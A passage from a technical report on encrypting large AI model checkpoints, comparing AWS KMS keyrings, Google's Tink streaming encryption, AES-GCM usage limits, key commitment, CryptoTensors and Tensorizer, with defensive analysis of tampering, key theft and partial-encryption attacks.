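wrapping key = HMAC-SHA256(branch key, 1 ‖ salt)

wrapped data key = salt ‖ Encrypt(wrapping key, data key, labels)

To read the shard, a server takes the salt from the file, recomputes the wrapping key and unwraps the data key. It calls KMS only when its cache has no valid copy of the branch key. The fleet of 1,000 servers makes 1,000 requests, as with the data-key cache, even though the 160 shards have 160 different data keys. Machines that write a checkpoint together can share a branch key, so the number of writers does not change the number of requests.

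The keyring also solves the problem with labels. It finds a cached branch key by name and version, so each shard can have its own number in the labels. But the HSM no longer checks those labels, because it unwraps only the branch key. The library on the server reads them from the encrypted file itself and checks them against the wrapped data key, so the loading program must compare them with the model, step and shard it expects.

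The hierarchical keyring moves part of KMS's work from the HSM to the server. It derives its wrapping keys in ordinary memory, where an intruder might find the branch key. It also depends on the DynamoDB table, because the wrapped data key stored beside the shards can't be decrypted unless the right version of the branch key survives in the table or a backup.

Most AI developers write their training and loading software in Python, and AWS warns that the keyring doesn't support multithreaded programs in the Python version of the library. A server that instead uses eight separate processes to load shards in parallel would normally have eight caches, which raises the fleet's total to 8,000 requests.

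### Withdrawn permission and stolen keys

If the owner learns that an intruder controls one of the 1,000 servers and immediately disables the root key, KMS refuses the next request. But data keys that are already unwrapped keep working until something needs the root key again, according to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*. With a cache, this delay lasts until the cached key expires.

The delay between disabling a root key and losing access to the data sometimes has no fixed limit. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted network disk attached to a virtual machine. The machine's hardware holds the disk's data key while the disk is attached, so disabling the root key has no effect until someone detaches the disk and tries to reattach it. A training machine could keep reading checkpoints from the disk for weeks.

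The owner can stop new downloads sooner by also withdrawing the server's S3 permissions. Neither measure removes weights that the server has already loaded. Caching a key that opens just one checkpoint does limited extra harm, since a server with that key has usually loaded the same weights or is about to. But the key is much easier to steal than the weights, because it is only 32 bytes and fits in a single message, whereas someone may notice 800 GB leaving a data center. The thief could then decrypt a copy of the shards from a less closely guarded place, such as a backup.

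A stolen branch key can do far more damage. If a training run saves 500 checkpoints under one version of a branch key, an evaluation server that loads a single checkpoint holds a key that can open all 500. The owner can reduce this risk by rotating the branch key often or by using a new one for each model. (The CryptoTensors case covers how many data keys a single checkpoint should have.) A bucket-level key can also open many files, but it stays inside S3, which already handles the unencrypted weights.

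### Choosing the cache limits

AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds* describes three limits on the data-key cache. The maximum age is required, but the library sets no upper bound on it. The other two limit how many messages (here, shards) and how many bytes a cached key may encrypt. Their defaults, 2³² messages and 2⁶³ − 1 bytes, are too high to be a real restriction. The byte limit would allow one key to encrypt about 11 million copies of the 800 GB checkpoint.

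For a single machine that writes the finished checkpoint, sensible limits would be 160 messages, 810 GB and 10 minutes. The byte limit leaves a little room for the shards' headers. At 2 GB per second, encryption takes just under 7 minutes, so one data key should last for the whole checkpoint. If encryption takes longer than 10 minutes, the library gets a second data key for the remaining shards, and each server has one more key to unwrap. The next checkpoint gets a new key regardless, because its labels contain a different step.

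On the servers that read the checkpoint, only the age limit matters, because the other two limits apply only to encryption. AWS's sample code for the hierarchical keyring sets the age limit to 600 seconds, but 60 seconds would suit the example better. A server that takes 10 minutes to load the weights would then call KMS about 10 times. The fleet would make 10,000 requests, averaging 17 per second and costing 3 cents in total. A server that lost its permission would also lose the use of the key within a minute. The main reason to choose a longer limit is that servers could keep loading during a KMS outage, a risk discussed in the Codefinger case.

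The cache limits apply only to programs that use the library, so they do not stop an intruder from using a key copied from memory. A short age limit gives an intruder less time to find the key, but AWS says only that the library removes an expired entry "as soon as possible". A loading program should therefore discard the whole cache once the weights are on the GPUs.

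## Google's Tink library and the encryption of very large files

After KMS returns a data key, the training job uses it to encrypt 800 GB without the HSM. Tink, a cryptography library from Google, has a streaming mode for files too large to process in one piece. It splits a file into segments and encrypts each one with AES-GCM so that a reader can detect if someone alters, moves or removes a segment.

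### Why one AES-GCM call is not enough

AES-GCM makes its pseudorandom stream in blocks of 16 bytes. For each block, it encrypts the nonce followed by a counter. The nonce takes up 12 of the 16 bytes, which leaves 4 bytes, or 2³² values, for the counter. The plaintext can use all but two of these, so the longest possible message is

(2³² − 2) × 16 = 2³⁶ − 32 bytes,

or about 68.7 GB. A program that ignored the cap would run through the counter a second time and repeat the stream, which is as bad as repeating a nonce. The 800 GB need at least 12 calls.

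Sharding solves the problem of the cap, since even 50 GB shards fit under it. The tag is a bigger problem because AES-GCM computes only one for the whole message, so a reader can't check it before processing the last byte. Gueron (2026) states in *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)* that decryption should release no plaintext until the check succeeds. A program that follows this rule must hold 5 GB of unverified weights for every 5 GB shard it is loading, or 50 GB with Hugging Face's current default shard size.

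Using the weights before checking the tag is risky because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format for weights, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶. An attacker who knows the original values, for example because a company left some layers of a public model unchanged, can replace them with values of his choice. Checking the tag will reveal the change, but by then a server that loads weights as it decrypts them may have copied most of the shard to its GPUs.

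AWS has had to deal with this in its S3 Encryption Client, a library separate from the AWS Encryption SDK. The client gives each S3 object its own 256-bit data key and encrypts the object with AES-GCM, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts*. Versions 1 and 2 released plaintext before checking the tag. AWS's *Supported encryption algorithms* explains that version 3 buffers the object by default until it has checked the tag, and advises against turning on "delayed authentication", which restores the earlier behaviour. But AWS's *Asynchronous programming in the Amazon S3 Encryption Client for Java* adds that the default mode can't decrypt objects larger than 64 MB. For a 5 GB shard, the client throws an error that directs the user to turn on delayed authentication.

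Partial reads have a similar weakness. An older AWS post explains that when a program fetches only some bytes of an object encrypted as a single message, the client decrypts them without authenticating them, because the tag covers the entire object. A server that fetches one tensor from a shard this way has no protection against tampering.

### How much one key can encrypt

Smaller messages solve both problems but need more nonces, none of which may repeat under the same key. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026) strongly encourages programs to generate nonces from a counter or something similar. Counters are awkward in a training run because if 20 machines write shards under one data key, no two can use the same number, and a job that restarts after a crash must not reset its counter to zero.

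Random nonces need no coordination, but two may be the same. For Q random 12-byte nonces, Gueron puts the probability of a repeat at no more than Q²/2⁹⁷. NIST, the US agency that standardized AES-GCM, allows a probability of at most 2⁻³² (about one in 4 billion), which limits a key to roughly 6 billion messages. One key would last for 38 million checkpoints if each shard were a single message, or about 8,000 if each message were a 1 MiB (2²⁰-byte) segment.

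The total amount of data also matters. AES turns different inputs into different outputs, so under one key AES-GCM never produces the same 16-byte block of its stream twice. Truly random blocks would eventually repeat: among N of them, the probability of a repeat is about N²/2¹²⁹. An attacker who sees enough output can therefore start to tell it from random data. Günther and colleagues, whose document is a draft from a research group that advises on internet cryptography, give this upper limit on the attacker's chance of doing so:

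(s + q + 1)² ÷ 2¹²⁹

Here s is the number of 16-byte blocks in all the messages together, and q is the number of messages. The 800 GB make 50 billion blocks, and q is too small by comparison to matter:

(5 × 10¹⁰)² ÷ 2¹²⁹ ≈ 2⁻⁵⁸

The limit grows with the square of the data, so about 8,000 such checkpoints under the same key bring it to 2⁻³². (This matches the figure for nonces because each 1 MiB segment contains 2¹⁶ blocks.) About 1,100 full training checkpoints of 5.6 TB each bring it to the same value.

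The draft lets each application's developers decide whether a risk of 2⁻³² is acceptable. The TLS target is below 2⁻⁶⁰ for a single key, and encrypting even one 800 GB checkpoint slightly exceeds that. Missing this target reduces the safety margin, but an attacker who can tell ciphertext from random data is still far from being able to read any weights.

A fresh key for each checkpoint improves matters considerably. The draft forbids using the single-key limit in this case, because an attacker with many targets needs to break only one of them. For AES-GCM with many keys, the limit is

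(q + v) × L × B ÷ 2¹²⁷

where q now counts the messages under all keys, v is the number of forgeries the attacker tries, L is the length of the longest message in blocks, and B is the largest number of blocks encrypted under any one key. Take 8,000 checkpoints with a key each, whose 160 shards are single messages, and an attacker who tries few forgeries. The formula gives 2⁻⁴³, about 2,000 times less than with one shared key. The risk also grows only in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so it would take 16 million of them to reach 2⁻³².

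This formula assumes that the keys are random and independent, and that the software randomizes its nonces. With 128-bit keys, it also assumes that the attacker can do no more than 2⁷⁰ operations of their own. TLS 1.3 randomizes each nonce by combining it with a secret random value, but software that encrypts files may not. The draft gives a cruder rule that doesn't require randomized nonces: multiply the single-key probability by the number of keys. For secrecy, that gives 8,000 × 2⁻⁵⁸, or about 2⁻⁴⁵, so the case for fresh keys holds even without randomized nonces.

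### How Tink encrypts a shard

Tink gives every file its own key without asking KMS for another one. Google specifies the method, called AES-GCM-HKDF streaming. With 256-bit keys and segments of 1 MiB, it encrypts a shard as follows:

1. Tink picks two random values, a 32-byte salt and a 7-byte nonce prefix. It writes them at the start of the file in a 40-byte header, whose first byte gives the header's length.
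2. It computes a file key from the data key, the salt and the associated data, such as "step 10,000, shard 17 of 160". The function that does this, HKDF, is built on HMAC, the keyed hash that KMS uses for its call keys.
3. It divides the shard into segments. Each takes up 1,048,576 bytes in the encrypted file, of which 16 are the tag. The first segment is 40 bytes shorter to make room for the header, and the last is as long as it needs to be.
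4. It encrypts each segment with AES-GCM under the file key. The 12-byte nonce consists of the prefix, the segment's number (4 bytes, starting from 0) and a final byte that is 1 for the last segment and 0 for all the others.

In the notation of the earlier cases:

file key = HKDF(data key, salt, labels)

nonce of segment i = prefix ‖ i ‖ last

encrypted segment i = Encrypt(file key, nonce of segment i, segment i)

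The labels appear only in the first line. A reader that supplies the wrong labels computes a different file key, so decryption fails at the first segment it tries.

A 5 GB shard becomes 4,769 segments, so the 160 shards have 763,040 in total. Their tags add 12.2 MB to the 800 GB, or 0.0015 percent. Tink also offers 4 KB segments for devices with little memory. Those would add 3.1 GB, still only 0.4 percent, but a GPU server doesn't need to save the megabyte of memory.

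Google is inconsistent about how large a file can be. Google's *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* gives a total of 2⁵¹ bytes in one place and up to 2⁶⁴ bytes per file in another. The segment number has 32 bits, so the real limit with 1 MiB segments is

2³² × (2²⁰ − 16) = 2⁵² − 2³⁶ bytes,

or about 4.5 PB. This is the formula in Google's own footnote, which rounds the result to 2⁵¹ when it is almost 2⁵². The figure of 2⁶⁴ can't be right for this segment size. None of this matters for a checkpoint, since the lowest figure is still 2,800 times the size of the example. A file of the full 2⁵² bytes would also stay within the data limit, because its 2⁴⁸ blocks under one file key give 2⁻³³.

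Tink stores the data key in a structure called a keyset and leaves the developer to protect it. A comment in the sample code of Google's *I want to encrypt large files or data streams* suggests encrypting the keyset with a key in a cloud KMS. The sample programs read an unencrypted keyset, with a warning not to do this in practice. A developer who copied them unchanged would encrypt the shards correctly but leave the key unencrypted on the same disk, with no HSM in the key hierarchy.

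Tink has built-in envelope encryption, which writes the wrapped data key in front of the ciphertext, according to Google's *Tink Wire Format*. But it encrypts the data with Tink's ordinary AEAD functions, which process each message whole, so it doesn't suit a 5 GB shard. For shards, the developer has to combine the streaming mode with a keyset wrapped by KMS.

### Tampering, truncation and partial reads

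When decrypting, Tink counts the segments instead of reading their numbers from the file, and it uses that count to build each nonce. A segment therefore decrypts only in its original position.

| Change to the encrypted shard | Why decryption fails |
|---|---|
| Segments 5 and 9 trade places | The reader puts the wrong number in both nonces |
| Segment 5 is missing | Every later segment has moved up by one number |
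| The file ends early, after segment 3,000 | The reader expects the last-segment byte to be 1, but the writer used 0 |
| Extra segments follow the original last one | The reader expects 0 there, but the writer used 1 |
| A segment comes from another shard | The other shard has a different salt, and so a different file key |

An attacker can still replace a whole file, including its header, with an older one. The rollback from the AWS KMS case also works here if a developer uses one data key for a whole training run and leaves the step number out of the labels. Google cites rollback protection as one reason that changing any part of a file requires re-encrypting all of it. Re-encryption stops an attacker from mixing old and new segments, but the complete old file stays valid as long as its key and labels do.

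Programmers also need to handle truncation carefully. Google warns that a program may report an error both at the normal end of a file and when decryption fails. If the caller treats the two alike, an attacker can truncate a file without being noticed. Google's Python sample handles the error, but it writes each block to the output file as soon as it has decrypted it. If a later segment fails, the sample logs the error and exits, leaving the truncated output on disk, where another program might mistake it for a complete shard. A safer program would write to a temporary file and rename it only after the last segment has decrypted successfully. With safetensors files, the loader has a second check, because the header gives the position of every tensor.

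Independent segments also allow a program to read part of a file. The byte at position x in the original shard is in segment

(x + 40) ÷ 1,048,560, rounded down,

and segment i starts exactly i MiB into the encrypted file, except for segment 0, which follows the header. Suppose a server wants a tensor of 100 MB that starts 3 GB into shard 17. It fetches the 40-byte header, computes the file key, and then fetches segments 2,861 to 2,956. Those 96 segments come to 100.7 MB, and each has its own tag, so the server can verify everything it reads. It can read the safetensors header from the front of the file in the same way. (CryptoTensors gets a similar result by encrypting each tensor separately.) Such a server would not notice that the end of the file was missing, but it would never accept a false weight.

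The AWS Encryption SDK also encrypts a file in pieces, which it calls frames. Each frame has its own sequence number, nonce and tag, and the last frame has a special marker, so the library detects reordering and truncation much as Tink does. At the default frame size of 4,096 bytes, the example file would have 195 million frames, and the 32 bytes of extra data in each would add 6.25 GB. Developers can set a larger frame size, which makes the difference in overhead negligible.

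### Hoang and Shen's analysis

Tink's design is based on STREAM, which four cryptographers published in 2015 with a security proof. STREAM forms nonces from a prefix, a counter and a last-segment flag but uses the same key for every file. *Security of Streaming Encryption in Google's Tink Library* (Hoang and Shen, 2020) explains why Google changed this. The counter and flag take 5 of AES-GCM's 12 nonce bytes, which leaves 7 for the prefix, too few to choose it safely at random. By the arithmetic used above for random nonces, the risk of two files sharing a prefix would pass 2⁻³² after about 5,800 files, or 36 checkpoints of 160 shards.

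Because each file has its own salt and key, a repeated prefix is harmless unless the salt also repeats under the same data key and labels. Even with the 16-byte salt of Tink's AES-128 version, the probability that both repeat among q files is at most q²/2¹⁸⁵. The 2015 proof no longer applied after the change, so Hoang and Shen wrote a new one.

In their model, the attacker faces many users at once, chooses the contents of the files they encrypt, and can submit any selection of segments for decryption in any order. He wins if he can tell the ciphertexts from random bits or get a forged segment accepted. The 2015 definition assumed that readers decrypt a file from start to finish. Hoang and Shen show that this is a real gap by constructing an artificial scheme that is secure when read in order and trivially breakable when read at random. Their theorem states

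Adv(streaming) ≤ Adv(AES-GCM) + Adv(key derivation)

where Adv is the attacker's advantage, a measure of how much better he does than by guessing. The proof changes the scheme in two steps. It first replaces the derived file keys with truly random ones. If the attacker does noticeably worse after that, he must have been exploiting the key derivation function, so the difference is at most the second term. Next, it replaces every ciphertext with random bits and rejects every forgery, and here the difference is at most the first term. After both changes, the ciphertexts contain no information and the attacker has nothing left to win.

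With the known results for AES-GCM filled in, the main data term depends on the total amount of data multiplied by the length of the longest file. This has the same form as the multi-key formula above, with B now the size of a single shard. For 8,000 checkpoints of 5 GB shards, the formula gives about 2⁻⁵⁰, even if a single data key from KMS serves all 8,000. The figure is 2⁻³² when one AES-GCM key encrypts everything.

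Hoang and Shen's main criticism is that Tink depends heavily on good random numbers. If the salts are random but a fault makes the prefix constant, the security bound becomes weaker. They propose two variants that need only unique values, and recommend one in which the key derivation function also produces a mask to hide the prefix. Google's current specification cites their analysis but keeps the original design. Hoang and Shen also wanted to replace HMAC with a faster function based on AES, but that would hardly speed up checkpoint encryption, because Tink derives a key only once per 5 GB shard.

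Failures of randomness are a practical concern for training software. Google warns that Tink's streaming mode may not be "fork safe". Many programs start parallel workers by forking, in which the operating system copies a running process, possibly including the state of its random number generator. Two workers could then pick the same salt and prefix for different shards and encrypt both shards with the same key and nonces. Giving every shard a different label would prevent this, since different labels lead to different file keys. Hoang and Shen are unsure how much protection labels offer in general, but shard and step numbers are unique by construction.

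### Key commitment

Hoang and Shen's model assumes that all keys are random and secret, so their theorem doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the keys. With AES-GCM, such an attacker can find two keys and two messages that produce the same ciphertext and tag, as Gueron describes. Encryption that prevents this is called key-committing, because the ciphertext commits the writer to one key.

Suppose a company approves checkpoints by recording a hash of each encrypted shard. An employee who prepares the release obtains two data keys, A and B, and builds a shard that is valid under both. The evaluation team receives the wrapped copy of A, and the production servers receive the wrapped copy of B. The hash and tag are correct in both places, but the two groups load different weights. The HSM does not detect the attack because both keys are genuine data keys with the right labels.

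Building such a shard takes little computation. For a given key and nonce, the tag is a simple algebraic function of the ciphertext. Someone who knows both keys can leave one 16-byte block open and solve an equation for the value that makes the two tags equal. They would have to do this once for every segment in Tink's streaming mode.

He can't choose both sets of weights freely, however. They come from the same ciphertext, so

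weights under A ⊕ weights under B = stream of A ⊕ stream of B

and the right-hand side is effectively random. Wherever one reader gets meaningful weights, the other gets noise. In an ordinary safetensors shard, the header would be noise under one of the keys and the loader would reject the file. If the format leaves the header unencrypted, the attacker can decide, tensor by tensor, which group gets the noise. That is enough to sabotage a model in production after it has passed its evaluation, but not to hide a second working model in the same bytes.

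The usual remedy is to store a value derived from the data key alongside the ciphertext and check it before decrypting. The value has to be long enough, typically 32 bytes, that nobody can find two keys that produce the same one. Gueron notes that the AWS Encryption SDK already uses key commitment. Tink's AES-GCM streaming header has no room for such a value. Tink's slower alternative probably avoids the problem because it computes its tags with HMAC-SHA256, which relies on a collision-resistant hash function.

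AWS's S3 Encryption Client lacked key commitment. *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025), an AWS security bulletin of 17 December, lists the flaw in the client's versions for six programming languages. The client can store an object's wrapped data key in the object's metadata or in a separate "instruction file", and only storage in an instruction file is vulnerable. According to *CVE-2025-14763* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, someone with write access to the bucket may be able to introduce a new wrapped key that decrypts the object to different plaintext. INCIBE lists the severity as medium, 6.0 out of 10 on the current scale.

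An attacker with write access could also replace the whole shard, so the flaw matters mainly where something else protects the ciphertext, such as a recorded hash or a storage rule against overwriting. The employee in the example could upload a shard with two valid keys, wait for approval, and then change only the instruction file.

AWS listed no workaround and released the fix in two stages. A minor update can read files with key commitment, and a new major version can also write them. AWS tells customers to upgrade every reader before they turn on the new format, since older clients can't decrypt it. If a company upgraded its training job before its 1,000 servers, the servers couldn't load the new checkpoints.

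### Proposed changes to AES-GCM

NIST is revising its 2007 AES-GCM standard. NIST (2024) announced modest changes, mainly clearer rules for nonces and an end to tags shorter than 96 bits, which are easier to forge. Tink and the AWS libraries described here already use 128-bit tags.

NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) also proposes a second mode, wGCM. It would use a version of AES with 32-byte blocks instead of 16-byte ones, and its 24-byte nonce would be long enough to choose at random for 2⁶⁴ messages under one key. The counter would have 64 bits, which would in practice remove the 68.7 GB cap. If the formula for repeated blocks carries over to the larger block size, it would give about 2⁻¹⁸⁸ for 800 GB under one key, instead of 2⁻⁵⁸.

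NIST has not yet decided how wGCM would compute its tags. It could use a new hash function on 32-byte blocks or run the existing one twice with independent keys. The second option would be faster but would require much tighter limits on the amount of data. The call for comments, which closed on 31 July 2026, did not include a draft text, so developers can't yet build on wGCM.

Gueron's DNDK-GCM uses ordinary AES and could run on existing AES-GCM code. It takes a 24-byte random nonce and encrypts the first 15 bytes, together with a settings byte and a small counter, under the data key. From the results, it derives a new 32-byte key for that message and, optionally, a 32-byte commitment value. The other 9 bytes of the nonce, padded with zeros, become the nonce for a normal AES-GCM call under the new key. With the commitment, this adds five AES operations and the setup of one new key. One data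 key could then encrypt 2⁶⁴ messages, compared with 6 billion using random 12-byte nonces. DNDK-GCM is only a proposal, an individual draft whose March 2026 version was due to expire in September.

Both proposals would make nonces easier to handle, and DNDK-GCM would add key commitment. Neither would let a server check a 5 GB message before reading all of it, and DNDK-GCM keeps the 68.7 GB cap. A program that wants to verify weights as they arrive, or to fetch a single tensor, would still have to divide the shard into segments and keep track of their order.

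## CryptoTensors and the choice of one key per tensor, shard or checkpoint

Tink derives a separate key for each file. The CryptoTensors format, which Zhu and colleagues published in December 2025, gives every tensor its own random data key, so a program can decrypt one weight matrix without the rest. This creates more keys to wrap, store and unwrap. Whether the separate keys limit the damage from a leak depends mostly on which key the loading program receives.

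### How CryptoTensors stores an encrypted model

CryptoTensors extends safetensors. The owner supplies a master key, a pair of signing keys and a list of tensors to encrypt. The library then saves a shard in four steps:

1. It generates a random data key for each listed tensor and encrypts the tensor with it, for example with AES-GCM.
2. It wraps each data key under the master key.
3. It writes the wrapped keys, nonces and tags into the header, next to the usual names, shapes and positions. It also adds directions for finding the master key and the public signing key, and rules about who may load the model.
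4. It signs the header with the private signing key. Anyone with the public key can then detect a change.

Because the nonces and tags are in the header, an encrypted tensor is as long as the original and stays in the same position. Each encrypted tensor adds about 0.25 KB to the header. Qwen3-32B, the largest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, has 707 tensors, which added 178 KB to a file of about 65 GB. An ordinary safetensors loader can open an encrypted file, but it would load the ciphertext as if it were weights.

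The header stays readable, so anyone who copies the file can work out the number of layers, their dimensions and the total number of parameters. Some developers keep these details secret, and for them the format protects less than encrypting the whole file would. One note in the CryptoTensors library's documentation describes the header as encrypted, but this contradicts both the paper and the format description on the same page.

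To load the model, a program fetches the public signing key, checks the signature and the rules, and obtains the master key. It decrypts each tensor only on first read, then keeps the plaintext in memory for later reads.

An attacker who can write to the storage can bypass the signature in two ways. The loader treats a file without CryptoTensors' key information as an ordinary safetensors file, so he can replace an encrypted shard with an unencrypted one. He can also forge a header and sign it with his own key, since the header specifies where the loader finds the public key. The owner has to configure the loader to refuse unencrypted files for this model and to accept only signing keys approved in advance.

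### The key broker and the master key

The master key can come from a local file or from a key broker, a service that decides which machines may have it. The loader sends the broker the header and measurements of its machine. If the signature is valid and the machine satisfies the rules, the broker returns the master key. The Weight Custody Manifest case examines how far a service can trust such measurements. The loader itself checks other rules, but an intruder who already has the master key can ignore them.

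Unlike this broker, AWS KMS keeps its top key and returns only the data key the caller asked it to unwrap. CryptoTensors' master key is more like the branch key in AWS's hierarchical keyring, because a machine that needs one tensor receives a key that can decrypt everything wrapped under it. If the owner uses one master key for a whole training run, an evaluation job that loads the checkpoint from step 10,000 can also decrypt every other checkpoint it can download. Zhu and colleagues assume the broker is trustworthy and do not analyze key distribution.

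A developer can limit this by requesting a new data key from KMS for each checkpoint and using it as the master key:

wrapped master key = Encrypt(root key, master key)

wrapped data key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

encrypted tensor = Encrypt(data key, tensor)

Only the operation in the first line happens inside the HSM. The library accepts additional key sources, so a developer could write one that sends the wrapped master key to KMS. Version 0.2 has functions that rewrap the data keys under a new master key without changing the tensors. AWS's ReEncrypt does the equivalent inside an HSM, whereas these functions hold the keys in the memory of an ordinary machine.

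### What the encryption costs

Zhu and colleagues timed six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For the largest, with every tensor encrypted, they measured the following with PyTorch, the most common machine-learning framework, and with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models:

| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary safetensors | Encrypted CryptoTensors |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to disk, PyTorch | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
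| Loading every tensor, PyTorch | 1.57 s | 95.3 s |
| Peak memory while loading, PyTorch | 65 GB | 195 GB |
| Loading in vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |
| Output speed in vLLM | 43.1 tokens/s | 42.9 tokens/s |

Output speed hardly changes because the weights are in plain form by the time the model runs.

Decryption accounts for very little of the extra loading time. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which the library spent 0.185 seconds copying the encrypted data into a new buffer, 0.055 seconds decrypting it and 0.168 seconds turning the result into a Python object. Copying also took up most of the 0.21 seconds that encryption added to saving, with 0.165 seconds for copying and 0.046 seconds for the cipher.

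Decryption therefore ran at about 5.6 GB per second. This figure is plausible because LMCache (2026), a project that stores language models' intermediate results, gives 4 to 8 GB per second per processor core for AES-GCM with 128-bit keys. At that speed, one core would decrypt the 800 GB example in 142 seconds, and three could keep up with a 100-gigabit network connection.

The 1.57 seconds for the unencrypted model can't be a first read from the disk. Loading 65 GB in that time means 41 GB per second, but the server kept its models on a 7,200 rpm hard disk, which reads a few hundred megabytes per second at best. Most likely the operating system still had the file in memory, since the server had 512 GB of RAM and ran each test 20 times. This is an inference from the numbers, which Zhu and colleagues present as realistic disk behaviour. The encrypted load, at 0.68 GB per second, was also too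 fast for the disk.

The 61-fold slowdown is for decryption relative to reading a file already in memory. On a newly started server, both versions would first have to wait for the disk or the network. With NumPy, a numerical library whose normal loading already copies the data, loading time rose only from 41 to 95 seconds.

The delay still matters on a fast network. At the prototype's 0.68 GB per second, a single process would take about 20 minutes to load 800 GB that the server could download in 64 seconds. Copying less data would reduce the delay, and according to its documentation, version 0.2 of the library can pass decrypted tensors to PyTorch without the last copy. It also encrypts in 2 MiB chunks instead of whole tensors, but the documentation includes no new timings.

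### CoreWeave's Tensorizer

CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, makes a library called Tensorizer that loads models quickly and avoids most of the copying. According to its *Tensor Encryption*, Tensorizer splits the weights into chunks of at most 2 MiB and encrypts each one in place with XSalsa20-Poly1305, another form of authenticated encryption. CoreWeave reports a decryption speed of 31 GiB per second on about 26 cores, enough to decrypt the 800 GB in 24 seconds. Decryption can overlap with the download, so most of that time need not add to the loading time. According to *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer*, the serving program vLLM can read these encrypted files directly.

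Tensorizer uses one 256-bit key per file and leaves the developer to protect it. The example code generates a random key and writes it to an ordinary file. The library can also derive a key from a password. Neither method uses an HSM, but the command-line tool also accepts an existing key, so a developer can encrypt a model with a data key from KMS.

Tensorizer's chunks have weaker protection against tampering than Tink's segments. CoreWeave states that Tensorizer does not detect reordered or truncated chunks and does not authenticate the names and shapes of tensors. An attacker with write access could swap two chunks, each holding about a million weights, and both would still pass their checks. The attacker could also swap the names of two layers of the same size. Neither swap lets the attacker insert chosen values, but both can damage the model.

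This omission isn't necessary for speed. CryptoTensors 0.2 adds each chunk's number to the nonce, much as Tink does with its segments. *SAFE* (Sullivan, 2026) proposes a general format for large encrypted files that also allows reading from any position and detects reordering, truncation and extension. Tensorizer is stricter than CryptoTensors in one respect, because it rejects unencrypted tensors if the developer requests decryption.

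### Encrypting only some tensors

CryptoTensors lets the owner leave some tensors unencrypted to save time. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B by encrypting random subsets of its 399 tensors. Writing the model to disk took about 5 percent longer with 10 percent of the tensors encrypted, and 56 percent longer with all of them encrypted. They cite research on model compression suggesting that a small fraction of the weights accounts for most of a model's predictive power, and conclude that an owner can get strong confidentiality by encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts.

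Their tests measured time and memory but did not include any attempt to restore a partly encrypted model. If the owner encrypts a tenth of the 800 GB, a thief can read the other 720 GB and the name and shape of every encrypted tensor. Compression research suggests that a model fails when it loses its most important weights, but the thief can fill the gaps with random numbers or with weights from a similar public model and train only those parts.

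Experiments on partly protected models suggest that this often works. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five designs for protecting neural networks on users' devices. Each design hid some of the weights in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that the device's owner can't inspect. One hid the 1 percent of weights with the largest values, and another hid 20 percent of the layers, chosen at random, and disguised the rest.

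The attacker built a copy from the visible weights and a public model, then trained it on a small number of the original's answers. With part of the model hidden, the copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made with the whole model hidden. With nothing hidden, they were 4.24 times as accurate. Partial protection therefore left the attacker with 85 to 90 percent of the advantage gained from seeing the whole model.

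These networks were older and smaller than today's large language models, and the attacker could query the original. A thief can't do that with the file alone, but many developers sell access to their models, so he may be able to pay to query the original.

The share of weights that an owner must encrypt also varies from model to model. In tests on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, *TT-SEAL* (2026) found that encrypting about half the weights of the ordinary version left an attacker no better off than someone who saw none of them. In a compressed version, encrypting over 90 percent was still not enough, because compression had removed redundancy and each remaining weight revealed more. An owner would have to run such attacks on every model to find a safe share, and a better attack could later make that share too small.

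Recent attacks on protected language models also show that designers have often underestimated what the visible part of a model reveals. Several designs disguise the weights that a device's GPU can access and keep the key to the disguise in the isolated area. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes attacks that recover secrets from such systems. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, a design meant to stop an earlier attack, and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes the existing methods as largely ad hoc and presents another attack. None of these attacks breaks AES, and a tensor encrypted by CryptoTensors would remain unreadable.

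Choosing more carefully what to withhold may help. *LoREnc* (2026) removes a selected component from the weight matrices instead of whole tensors, and tests the result against attackers who try to restore the model by fine-tuning. Its main test case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, so the results are weak evidence for language models.

Partial encryption is sound when the unencrypted part was never secret. If a company keeps a public model unchanged and trains a small adapter on its own data, encrypting only the adapter hides everything the company added. Zhang and colleagues applied this principle in their own defence. They separated the public and private parts before training and hid all of the private part, which limited attackers to what they could achieve against a fully hidden model. If the company instead fine-tunes all the weights, its private information may be spread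 throughout the model, and it should encrypt every tensor. Encrypting 800 GB takes 142 seconds of one core's time, so encrypting only some of the tensors would save little.

### How many keys a checkpoint needs

The table assumes that the 800 GB example has 1,600 tensors, or ten in each 5 GB shard, but the number depends on the model's design. Models that split each layer into many small expert networks can have tens of thousands. The other columns assume one key per 5 GB shard, one per file at Hugging Face's 50 GB default, or one for the whole checkpoint. The last row assumes that only the keys tie the files together.

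| | One per tensor | One per 5 GB shard | One per 50 GB file | One per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data keys | 1,600 | 160 | 16 | 1 |
| KMS unwraps for 1,000 servers, without a master key | 1,600,000 | 160,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| KMS unwraps with one master key for the checkpoint | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Not needed |
| Weights that one leaked data key can decrypt | 0.5 GB on average | 5 GB | 50 GB | 800 GB |
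| Smallest part the owner can share by key | A tensor | A shard | A file | The checkpoint |
| Moving whole tensors into files of another size | Copy the ciphertext and sign new headers | Decrypt and re-encrypt | Decrypt and re-encrypt | Decrypt and re-encrypt if each file is encrypted as a unit |
| Detects a shard from another checkpoint | No | No | No | Yes, if the loader uses this key for every shard |

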